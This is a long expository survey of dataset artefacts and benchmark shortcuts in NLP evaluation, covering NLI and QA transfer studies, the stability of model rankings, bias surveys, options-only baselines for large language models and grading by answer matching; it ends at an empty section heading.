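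Proebsting and Poliak used Jaccard similarity to check whether GPT-4 was copying SNLI. This is the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. For one caption, SNLI has "There are two women outdoors" and GPT-4 wrote "People are outdoors". They share two of six distinct words, which gives 0.33. The average for GPT-4 was 0.20, so it wasn't copying SNLI word for word. A manual review of thousands of examples suggested that it wasn't paraphrasing either.

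This doesn't rule out SNLI's influence, because a model could learn the crowdworkers' habits and apply them in new sentences. Proebsting and Poliak wanted to check for this by including models with public training data, but those models couldn't write accurate entailments. Proebsting and Poliak also used only one prompt. Giving the same models the same captions with different instructions would show how much of the overlap comes from the prompt's wording.

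Hypotheses written by different language models also share clues. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses scored between 68% and 81% on another's, though three different companies made the models. Writing the training data with one language model and the test data with another therefore doesn't make the test independent. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may leave different clues.

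Some social biases also carried over. As in SNLI, the language models' hypotheses associated women with appearance and leisure, and men with work and physical activity. In GPT-4's text, "baking" and "dress" tended to occur with "woman", and "mowing" and "suit" with "man". There were exceptions. For example, Llama 2 and Mistral associated "scientist" with captions about a woman. Race and ethnicity came up much less often in the models' hypotheses than in the crowdworkers'.

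### Reading tests that resemble each other

In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) measured how well question-answering models transfer between ten datasets. They trained a BERT model on 75,000 examples from one large dataset and tested it on the others. The table shows four of the datasets. Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and NewsQA's questions about news articles. SearchQA and this version of TriviaQA combine existing trivia questions with text snippets from Google. The scores are the percentage of the model's answers that exactly match the correct one.

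| Trained on | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 60.7 |

How well the model trained on SearchQA seems to generalise depends on which other dataset it is tested on. On TriviaQA, it reached 88% of the score of a model trained on TriviaQA, but on SQuAD it reached only 30% of the score of a model trained on SQuAD. Across all the datasets, even the best choice of other training data lowered the score by an average of 31.5%.

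TriviaQA pairs the same questions with different texts, which let Talmor and Berant isolate the effect of the source text. On Google snippets, a model trained on Google snippets scored 60.7, while one trained on Wikipedia pages scored 48.4. On Bing snippets, the model trained on Google snippets scored 53.6, about the same as a model trained on Bing snippets (53.1), so changing the search engine hardly changes the kind of text.

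A large drop in score on a new benchmark doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill being tested. HotpotQA and WikiHop both require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, but a model trained on HotpotQA scored only 10.2 on WikiHop, compared with 52.9 for one trained on WikiHop. WikiHop's questions are pairs of a name and a relation, not sentences. After further training on at most 15,000 WikiHop examples, the HotpotQA model reached 49.3. Much of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar form of the questions, though the extra training may also have taught the model clues specific to WikiHop.

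### Four new tests for SQuAD

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, wrote four new test sets for SQuAD, changing only the source text. They kept the original interface, instructions, time limits and worker qualifications, and paid the same hourly rate, adjusted for inflation. They then tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard. As a human comparison, some of the researchers practised on 500 SQuAD questions and then answered about 1,000 from each test set.

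| Source of the new passages | Average drop in models' F1 | Drop in people's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

People's scores barely changed on Reddit and Amazon, so harder questions can't explain most of the drop in the models' scores. Differences in answer types or in the reasoning required didn't explain much of it either.

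The small drops are harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues divide the difference between an old and a new score into three parts:

difference = overfitting to the old test questions + difference between the two sources of data + luck in drawing the new questions

The new Wikipedia test was meant to detect the first part, and its results gave no evidence that years of competition had produced models suited only to the old questions. But a bias shared by both sources appears in none of the three parts, because it raises both scores and cancels out. Crowdworkers who could see the passage wrote the questions for all four new tests, so the word-matching shortcut could work on each of them. The questions in the new tests matched the grammar of their answer sentences about as closely as those in SQuAD did, and slightly more closely on Reddit and Amazon. The drop of 3.8 points on newspaper text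 therefore shows that models cope well with a change of source, but they may still rely on the shortcut.

### When rankings survive

Researchers often care more about which of two models is better than about a model's exact score. If a bias raises every score by a similar amount, the ranking may still be right.

The SQuAD experiment supports this view. On each new test, a linear fit to the models' original scores explained between 89% and 99% of the variation between models. A one-point improvement on SQuAD corresponded to about 0.9 points on the new Wikipedia test and 1.4 on the Amazon test. XLNet, the top model on SQuAD, was one exception. It lost nearly 10 points on *New York Times* articles and fell to fifth place on Amazon reviews.

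Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, asked whether better methods on one benchmark are also better on others. They trained and tested 20 methods separately on each of 32 benchmarks and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of methods in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With no ties, a Kendall's τ of 0.8 means that two benchmarks agree on the order of 90% of the pairs of methods. SQuAD had a τ of 0.87 with NewsQA, whose question writers saw only a summary of the article, and 0.84 with Natural Questions, whose questions come from search logs. So differences in how people wrote the questions had little effect on which methods did best.

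Two benchmarks can rank methods alike because both reward the same shortcut. Liu and colleagues built an artificial benchmark, FuzzySyntheticQA, with passages of 150 random words. To make a question, they chose one word in the passage as the answer, took the words around it, swapped some for similar words, shuffled them slightly and left some out. The model had to find the answer by matching the remaining words to the passage. FuzzySyntheticQA ranked methods that predate pretrained models such as BERT in much the same order as SQuAD did. SQuAD's ranking of those older methods may therefore largely reflect skill at matching similar words, and its agreement with other human-written benchmarks doesn't rule this out. The rankings from SQuAD and FuzzySyntheticQA no longer agreed for pretrained models, which suggests that these models' advantage on SQuAD came from something more than word matching.

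A ranking can also be stable and wrong if only some models use a clue. The model from the first example has a skill of 60% but scores 72% because it uses the clue. It would beat a model that has a skill of 65% but ignores the clue by seven points on every benchmark with the clue, and lose to it by five points on a benchmark without it. Models with equal scores on one benchmark can also differ on another. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports large differences in how well models generalise to HANS, even among models with similar scores on MultiNLI.

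Rankings also differ between benchmarks for other reasons. On the bAbI tasks, most methods scored either close to 100% or close to chance, so the scores gave little basis for ranking them. ReCoRD, another benchmark, excludes every question that one strong model answered correctly, and its ranking of methods weaker than that model did not match SQuAD's.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that developers of large language models use knowledge about the test tasks during training to differing degrees, which distorts comparisons between models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average τ between the rankings from two benchmarks was only 0.52, and even for two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, it was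 only 0.55. When they fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training data before testing it, the average rose to 0.76. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar improvement for GSM8K and MathQA with a method that doesn't need the training data.

So unequal preparation explains much of the disagreement. But fine-tuning on a benchmark also lets every model learn its clues, and the 24 benchmarks include MultiNLI and OpenBookQA, where clues or writers' habits are known to help models. Agreement may have risen partly because some models are better at picking up any pattern, valid or not. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the largest will outscore the smallest on almost any benchmark.

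### What an independent test needs

A second dataset can expose a bias only if the process that caused the bias was different there. That means changing four things:

1. **Writers.** Otherwise a model can use what it has learned about particular people, as on OpenBookQA. New writers alone are not enough, because GPT-4 reproduced many of the crowdworkers' clues.
2. **Instructions.** Asking for a sentence that is definitely false leads different writers to similar solutions, such as negation or an incompatible activity.
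3. **Source text.** Photo captions make "sleeping" a sign of contradiction, and models trained on one kind of text do better on text that resembles it.
4. **Answer construction.** If both benchmarks take right answers from people and wrong ones from a language model, a model can use the difference in style on both. HaluBench, with its items copied from HaluEval, is an extreme case.

Few pairs of benchmarks meet all four conditions. The questions in Natural Questions and SQuAD were written by different people in different circumstances, but both benchmarks take their passages from Wikipedia. Benchmark makers also often reuse older data, and Bean and colleagues recommend that they acknowledge the resulting limitations. Without a record of where the items came from, a researcher could easily choose a second benchmark that contains part of the first.

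When everything changes at once between two datasets, a drop in score could come from the loss of a clue, from harder questions or from a different task, as with HotpotQA and WikiHop. Comparing people's scores on both datasets shows whether one is harder. Training a partial-input classifier on the first dataset and testing it on the second shows whether the clues it can find carry over, though it will miss clues that depend on both parts of the input.

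For subjective tasks, the annotators need to differ too. Two hate-speech datasets could have different posts, writers and instructions and still share a bias against African American English if the annotators of both were mostly White and knew nothing about who wrote the posts. A classifier that learned this bias from one dataset would score well on the other, so the scores alone would not reveal the bias.

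## What do surveys say about dataset bias and tests of generalisation?

A researcher who wants an independent test needs to know which biases two datasets might share. Surveys are an obvious place to look, but they classify different things and don't all use "bias" in the same sense.

### Where bias enters the research process

Some surveys sort biases by their source. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) adapts a scheme from older work on research methods and describes more than forty possible sources of bias in six stages of research, from reading the literature to publishing the results. It defines bias as systematic error, which, unlike random error, doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

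They also summarise a 2021 survey of language processing by Hovy and Prabhumoye, which defines bias as a gap between the intended and actual distributions of labels and user attributes. Taken literally, this definition would miss many artefacts. In SNLI, for example, the labels are balanced as its makers intended, but particular words are linked to particular labels.

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) deals mainly with biases that make a system unfair to some group of people. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) covers both unfair representation and shortcuts.

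| Survey | Where collection and annotation belong | Evaluation data that don't represent the target population |
|---|---|---|
| Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski | Both in the data collection stage | "Evaluation bias", in the stage of interpreting results |
| Hovy and Prabhumoye | Two separate sources, data selection and annotation | Part of the definition, which covers both training and use |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Biases in data, such as "representation bias" from sampling and "measurement bias" from the choice of what to measure | "Evaluation bias", from unsuitable benchmarks |
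| Paullada and colleagues | Dataset design and development | A benchmark for a practical task must resemble the data the system will meet in use |

Putting training data and evaluation data in separate categories can hide a common cause. Suppose that 90% of the faces in a collection have lighter skin, and that a system trained on part of it recognises 98% of those faces and 70% of the others. On a random test part it scores

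0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2%

but in a population with equal numbers of both it would score 84%. One decision about which photos to collect made the system worse for some people and also hid the problem. Scoring each group separately would reveal it. That is harder to do for an artefact, because researchers first have to discover which examples contain the clue.

Paullada and colleagues stress that annotators interpret what they label. They describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet by following its original procedure. The new collection had different statistical properties, mainly because of how the researchers combined several annotators' answers into one label. Changing the required level of agreement produced very different datasets.

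The surveys attribute many shortcuts to assumptions in the task design and to vague instructions. This is only part of the explanation, because the experiment with graduate students showed that writers also copy the examples in detailed instructions.

Shortcuts can also make a meaningless task look solvable. Paullada and colleagues discuss a system that supposedly predicted people's sexuality from photos of their faces. A later audit found that it was picking up stereotypical choices of grooming and self-expression. Paullada and colleagues therefore want evidence that success on a benchmark meant to measure an ability depends on something that can be defined outside the task and is useful in other tasks.

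### One transfer test on five axes

Other surveys classify tests by how the test data differ from the training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers and classifies their 619 experiments on five axes. The last column of the table applies these axes to a BERT model fine-tuned on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI.

| Axis | Options | SNLI to MultiNLI |
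|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness | Intrinsic: has the model learned inference itself? |
| Type of generalisation | Compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness | Robustness, and arguably across domains |
| Type of shift | Covariate, label, full, multiple, assumed | Covariate, if the labels mean the same in both |
| Source of the shift | Natural, natural data split artificially, one part generated, all generated | Natural |
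| Locus (where the shift occurs) | Training to test, fine-tuning to test, pretraining to training, pretraining to test, multiple | Fine-tuning to test |

"Natural" here means only that researchers used existing datasets without altering them for the test. It includes hypotheses that crowdworkers wrote to order.

Let x be the input, here a premise and a hypothesis, and y the label. In a covariate shift between training and test data, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. In a label shift, p(y|x) changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. In a full shift, both change. Hupkes and colleagues call a shift "assumed" when researchers claim it without checking how the training and test data are related.

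The move from SNLI to MultiNLI is a covariate shift only if annotators of both corpora would give the same pair the same label. They might not, because SNLI's annotators could assume that both sentences describe the same event, while someone labelling sentences from a news report may not assume this.

Even a true covariate shift may leave a clue intact. Let c be the clue, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and r the rest of the input. Then

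p(y|c) = Σᵣ p(y|c, r) × p(r|c)

The first factor is the same in both datasets, but the second can change. Unless it changes in a way that stops negation from predicting contradiction, a model can keep using that clue. Hupkes and colleagues give HANS, which was built to break the link between word overlap and entailment, as an example of a covariate shift. Under their scheme, the shift from SNLI to MultiNLI normally counts as one too, although negation predicts contradiction in both corpora. We therefore can't tell from the type of shift whether a test can expose a shortcut.

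In Hupkes and colleagues' review, more than 30% of the experiments tested generalisation across domains, and almost half used natural shifts. Only 3% were motivated by fairness. Assumed shifts had become more common, which they attribute to large training collections that outsiders often can't inspect. These figures cover only papers in one archive with a form of "generalise" in the title or abstract, and they acknowledge that their search may have missed work on fairness and on transfer between languages.

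### Natural, debiased and adversarial tests

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares three lines of research that had developed largely separately.

| Test data | How researchers make them | What they need to know | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | Take text from another genre or group of people | How the domains differ | Accuracy or F1 |
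| Debiased | Break a known pattern, or filter out examples that a simple classifier finds easy | The bias, unless they use a filter | Accuracy or F1 |
| Adversarial | Change the text until a particular model makes a mistake | Something about the model, at least its answers | Share of attacks that succeed, number of attempts |

An adversarial test can directly expose a model's use of a shortcut. In one example, a passage says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. The model answered correctly until Jia and Liang added a sentence about Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". It then answered Jeff Dean, evidently because the added sentence used words similar to those in the question.

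An attack's success rate shows how easily someone can fool a model, not how often the model will fail on ordinary text. Li and colleagues warn that attacks can also produce unnatural sentences or accidentally change the right answer.

A natural shift has the opposite weakness, since it may leave a clue in place because nobody designed it to remove one. Li and colleagues give the move from MultiNLI to SNLI as an example of a change of genre, but the two corpora share some clues.

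Debiasing a test removes only the patterns that its makers knew about or that their filter could detect, so "debiased" describes their aim and not necessarily the result. Li and colleagues list SWAG among debiased datasets, although four years earlier BERT had answered about three-quarters of its questions correctly from the endings alone.

Surveys also differ in the names they use. Li and colleagues call HANS a debiased dataset, while Hupkes and colleagues call it a generated shift. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, treat it as adversarial evaluation, even though its makers wrote it from templates and didn't adjust each example to fool a particular model. Li and colleagues use "label distribution shift" to mean a change in p(y), such as a higher share of contradictions, whereas Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" to mean a change in the right answer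 to the same input.

### How many datasets has anyone checked?

Schlegel and colleagues reviewed 69 papers on weaknesses in NLI, which they define broadly enough to include reading comprehension. They found the papers by following citations to and from three influential studies. They divide the methods into three groups:

- **Investigating data:** partial-input baselines, searches for words that predict the label, and reading examples by hand.
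- **Investigating models:** adversarial evaluation and "stress tests", which isolate one skill, such as understanding definitions.
- **Improving models:** changes to the training data, the training procedure or the model's design.

They also looked up 75 datasets and found no information about spurious correlations for 36 of them. This count is from 2020, but it shows how much knowledge of artefacts depended on which datasets researchers had examined. Twenty of the 69 papers analysed SNLI and 22 analysed MultiNLI. NLI has short inputs and three fixed labels, which makes correlations easy to find. In reading comprehension, the answer can be almost any stretch of a passage, and Schlegel and colleagues found little work on such correlations there. NLI's poor reputation may therefore be partly due to how easy it is to check.

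The review by Bean and colleagues covers many more kinds of benchmark. They started with 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then selected 522, and 29 experts kept 445 of those. In a check of 50 papers, the model wrongly rejected one of the nine that a human reviewer would have kept. The experts recorded how each benchmark's makers supported their claims and how they chose its items, including whether they used convenience sampling (taking whatever data are readily available).

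| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Used only convenience sampling | 12.3% |
| Combined convenience sampling with other methods | 27.0% |
| Used random sampling at least partly | 17.1% |
| Took all items from another benchmark | 7.7% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |
| Compared results with those on similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

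Some of these figures are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. The first two rows follow its results section and add up to 39.3%, but its recommendations give 27.0% as the share that used convenience sampling at all. The results also give 38.2% as the share that used exams and other existing sources, while the recommendations give the same figure as the share that reused either earlier benchmarks or exams. The second description can't be right if 42.6% reused earlier benchmarks alone.

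The experts also often disagreed. Two of them independently reviewed each of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues measured agreement with

κ = (Pₒ − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where Pₒ is the share of cases in which the two agreed and k is the number of possible answers. A κ of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On whether the makers had defended their benchmark's validity, the experts agreed 53.7% of the time. With three possible answers, that gives

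(0.537 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.305

The average κ over all questions was 0.524, but κ for the sampling method was only 0.122. The shares for convenience and random sampling are therefore rough estimates. The finding that few makers reported uncertainty is probably more reliable, since 16% is far from a majority.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 for *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). They also followed citations from well-known papers, and grouped the criticisms under nine headings without fixing the categories beforehand. The first covers data collection, annotation and documentation. Poor documentation is a common complaint, and the survey of 135 hate-speech datasets supports it with figures.

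In one of their examples, a model seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains doctors use to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. This kind of dataset bias can arise wherever people collect data after someone has acted on the answer, and it doesn't depend on annotators' writing habits.

Eriksson and colleagues included only work that mainly criticises benchmarks, so their review can't show how common each problem is. It also contains at least one mistake about a benchmark, describing HellaSwag as a test of ethics and morals when it tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text.

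### Can a bias be accurate?

The surveys largely agree that decisions about data can bias a result before anyone trains a model, and that a high score on a familiar test set is weak evidence of ability. They disagree about what to call a bias. Mehrabi and colleagues include "historical bias", which can be present even in a perfect sample. For example, a 2018 image search for female chief executives found few, when women led only 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski say that a real difference between populations, even an unfair one, isn't a bias. However, they too include historical bias when they sort another survey's categories into stages. A benchmark that samples accurately could therefore still be biased under some definitions.

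The definitions matter even more for biases that datasets share. Li and colleagues first define a biased feature as one that is irrelevant to the task in the true distribution but looks relevant in the training data. Their formula, however, defines it as a feature present in the original distribution and absent from the shifted one. A word that spuriously predicts the label in both SNLI and MultiNLI is a bias by the first definition but not by the second, because it is present in both distributions. The first definition is better, but nobody can observe the true distribution directly.

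None of the counts above measures how many clues two datasets share. Bean and colleagues come closest with their record of reused items, which shows that many benchmarks derive from the same earlier sources but not which clues they took from them.

Bean and colleagues also recommend comparing each benchmark with others, using two ideas from psychology. A benchmark has convergent validity if its scores agree with those on tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if its scores don't agree too closely with those on tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to 56 benchmarks.

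A clue shared by tests of the same ability can raise convergent validity. Checking discriminant validity may expose the problem if the clue also occurs in tests of other abilities, as negation does in both NLI and fact checking. But the benchmark will pass both checks if the clue occurs in every test of one ability and in no other tests.

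## Do these clues still inflate the scores of large language models?

Most of the classifiers described so far learned a benchmark's clues by training on it. A model trained on half a million SNLI pairs has many chances to learn that "nobody" is associated with the contradiction label. Developers usually test a large language model without training it on the benchmark first. They put each question in a prompt, perhaps after a few solved examples, so it isn't obvious how the model would learn that benchmark's clues.

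A large language model could still learn these clues in three ways. The solved examples in its prompt may contain a pattern that it can copy. Its training data may include the benchmark, or an older one made the same way. It may also have learned from general text how people write tests, for instance that the option unlike the other three is often the right one.

*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) tested the effect of the examples with 1,000 questions made of random words. Each had four random options, one of them marked as right at random, so a model should score 25%. The researchers gave 13 models five solved examples before each question and put the right answer in the same position in the examples and the question. Some models then had median scores above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. Some models referred to the examples' answers in their written reasoning. When the researchers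 replaced the letters A to D with dashes and had the models write out the chosen answer, the medians fell by 12.5 to 52 points. Models will therefore follow a pattern in as few as five examples. But the researchers created this pattern deliberately, and a benchmark that shuffles its answers wouldn't contain it.

### Answering from the options alone

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) applied the partial-input method to four prompted open models, giving them the answer options without the question. They tested the models on ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag, using prompts with five to 25 solved examples, also without questions. The models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. LLaMA-2 made the largest gain, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline.

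To test whether memorisation was the reason, they showed the models each question with four identical copies of the right answer, with four blank options or with no options, and asked for the letter. Only a model that remembered the answer key could do better than chance, and the models beat the baseline only once, and only barely. This test would miss a model that had seen the same options in a different order.

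To test whether an option alone could reveal if it was correct, Balepur and colleagues had the models label each option true or false separately. If a model labelled two options true and one of them was right, it scored 1/2, the chance of picking the right one at random from the two. If it labelled all of them false, it scored 1/4. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have gained something by comparing them. On HellaSwag, two of the models scored higher when they saw one ending at a time. This is consistent with the style of each ending providing a clue, because HellaSwag is the only one of the three benchmarks that combines human-written right answers with machine-written wrong ones.

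A model can also infer the missing question from the answer options. When asked to write the question and then answer it, the models scored about as well on ARC and MMLU as they had when choosing directly from the options. Balepur and colleagues examined 50 cases in which LLaMA-2 picked the right answer on ARC this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question LLaMA-2 had written, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original.

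### What reasoning models write down

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers some evidence of how they choose. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The prompts had no solved examples from which the models could have learned the clues. All 12 models scored well above chance when shown only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

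Reasoning helped less when the question was missing. It significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was included (27 according to the paper's introduction), but in only 15 when it was not. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's options-only score only slightly.

The researchers then sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning about ARC questions by strategy.

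| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Living things "need energy to survive", so that option is probably right |
| Rejecting false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Noticing a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Only the last of these is a shortcut in the usual sense. Shallow cues were also more common when models chose the wrong answer. When models guessed the question on ARC, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they chose the right answer and 9% of the time if they chose the wrong one.

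This gap is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. A model that picked the right option because of a shallow cue could still make up a question to fit that option, and the question would be more likely to match the original than one made up to fit a wrong option. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The models' reasoning passed three checks, including whether it mentioned clues that the researchers had planted, but Balepur and colleagues treat it only as "soft evidence".

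They also show how to act on it. One question asks which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

### Training a model to find the clues

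A prompted model may miss clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. When a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half of the test questions and scored it on the other half.

The raw scores are hard to compare because the benchmarks have different numbers of options. The last column therefore estimates c, the share of answers that can be identified from the options alone. The calculation is the same as for SNLI and MultiNLI, but with k options instead of three labels: accuracy = c + (1 − c)/k.

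| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | Share given away (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

On MMMU-Pro the model saw neither the question nor the image. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag. Prompted models that see only the endings do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but after fine-tuning, GoldenSwag was the easier of the two.

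These scores show what a model could learn from the options, but a prompted model uses less. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The same formula gives a c of about 14%, less than half of the 34% after fine-tuning.

### Why machine-written distractors make it worse

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo that raise the number of options from four to ten. The share of questions whose answers can be worked out from the options alone rose from 19% in MMLU to 34% in MMLU-Pro, even though adding options should have made guessing harder.

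A model that can recognise GPT-4 Turbo's style can rule out the six added options and score 25% by guessing among the other four. If it also used whatever clues MMLU's own options contain, it would score about 39%, close to the 41% that Chandak and colleagues measured. This rough check suggests that the extra distractors did little to stop a model trained on the clues.

Using several language models to write the distractors may not help much. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors written by different models resembled one another but generally not the human-written ones. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that when models write whole questions, they also tend to put the right answer in some positions more often than others, and larger models aren't reliably better. Shuffling the options corrects this position bias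 but doesn't change how the options are written.

The problem also affects questions written entirely by a language model. For YourBench, a model writes the question and every option from a source document, and Chandak and colleagues' classifier still scored 61% on its imitation of MMLU. This may be because taking a right answer from a document is a different writing task from inventing wrong ones. In the Story Cloze Test, that kind of difference left traces even when the same person wrote both the right and wrong answers. SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from language models, also gave away more answers than MMLU.

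Machine-written distractors can lower scores too. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to look for flaws in multiple-choice questions. The tool flagged 17% of MMLU-Pro's questions for implausible distractors, compared with 7% of MMLU's, and 22% for having more than one right answer, compared with 10%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes. The official answer is "zero", but an added distractor, "does not change", is also correct, so a model that picks it loses a point.

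### Grading the answer instead of the choice

Chandak and colleagues recommend leaving out the multiple-choice options. In answer matching, a model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then decides whether that answer means the same thing as the official one. This is easier than judging an answer without the official one, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

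To test how well this works, they used hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, because software can reliably check free answers to them by testing whether two expressions are equal. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the problems and measured how well each grading method agreed with the software. Their measure, Scott's π, is like the κ in the review by Bean and colleagues, except that it estimates chance agreement from how often each verdict occurs.

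| Grading method | Agreement with correct grading (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge, without the official answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Picking the option the model finds most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |

Lucky guesses can't explain all of the disagreement for multiple choice. The model could solve about 52% of the problems. Guessing among four options on the other 48% would have earned it credit for another 12%, giving a π of about 0.75. The actual π was 0.26, and 85% of the errors in multiple-choice grading gave the model credit for a problem it couldn't solve by itself. Together, these figures imply that it picked the right option on roughly 60% of the problems it couldn't solve.

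Some of that success may come from clues in the options, but a model can also use the options together with the question, by substituting each one into an equation or choosing the number closest to its own wrong result. The gap between multiple-choice and free-answer scores therefore measures all the help that the options give, including help from clues.

Chandak and colleagues also had people grade answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models used as graders agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, models scored more than 20% lower with free answers than with options, and the best free-answer score was only 60%. In the MMLU-Pro rankings, Gemma-3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell considerably, while small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini tended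 to rise. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

The method only works for questions that make sense without their options and have only one right answer. Filtering for these removed more than half of the questions, and a larger share of those left were on science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the grader by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

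### Is it cheating to guess the question?

A high score from a model that sees only the answer options doesn't prove that a benchmark is flawed. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model could pick the can because it is the only drink. It could also use the knowledge that the question tests, by noticing that only the can is easy to recycle, inferring that the question is about recycling, and answering that question.

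BenchMarker is designed to distinguish shortcuts from cases where a model works out the question from the answer options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and another model compares the guess with the original. The tool reports a shortcut if the majority answer is right but the guessed question is wrong. On TruthfulQA, this method reduced the share of suspicious questions from 83% to 6%. The tool reported shortcuts in 12% of questions in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, 31% in HellaSwag and 34% in GoldenSwag. GPT-5's comparisons matched human judgements on 82% of 271 test items, whereas always answering "no shortcut" would have matched 64%.

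The tool can miss shortcuts, because the models choose an answer before they guess the question. If the options are full statements about one topic, they reveal what the question is about even when the model used a shortcut to choose its answer. The fall from 83% to 6% may therefore be too large.

It can also count lucky guesses as shortcuts. If three models guessed independently, at least two would be right 16% of the time with four options, but only 3% of the time with ten. Luck could therefore explain most of the 12% for MMLU, but probably not most of the 12% for MMLU-Pro, so the equal figures are compatible with Chandak and colleagues' finding that MMLU-Pro's options reveal more about the answer.

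### Available clues and used clues

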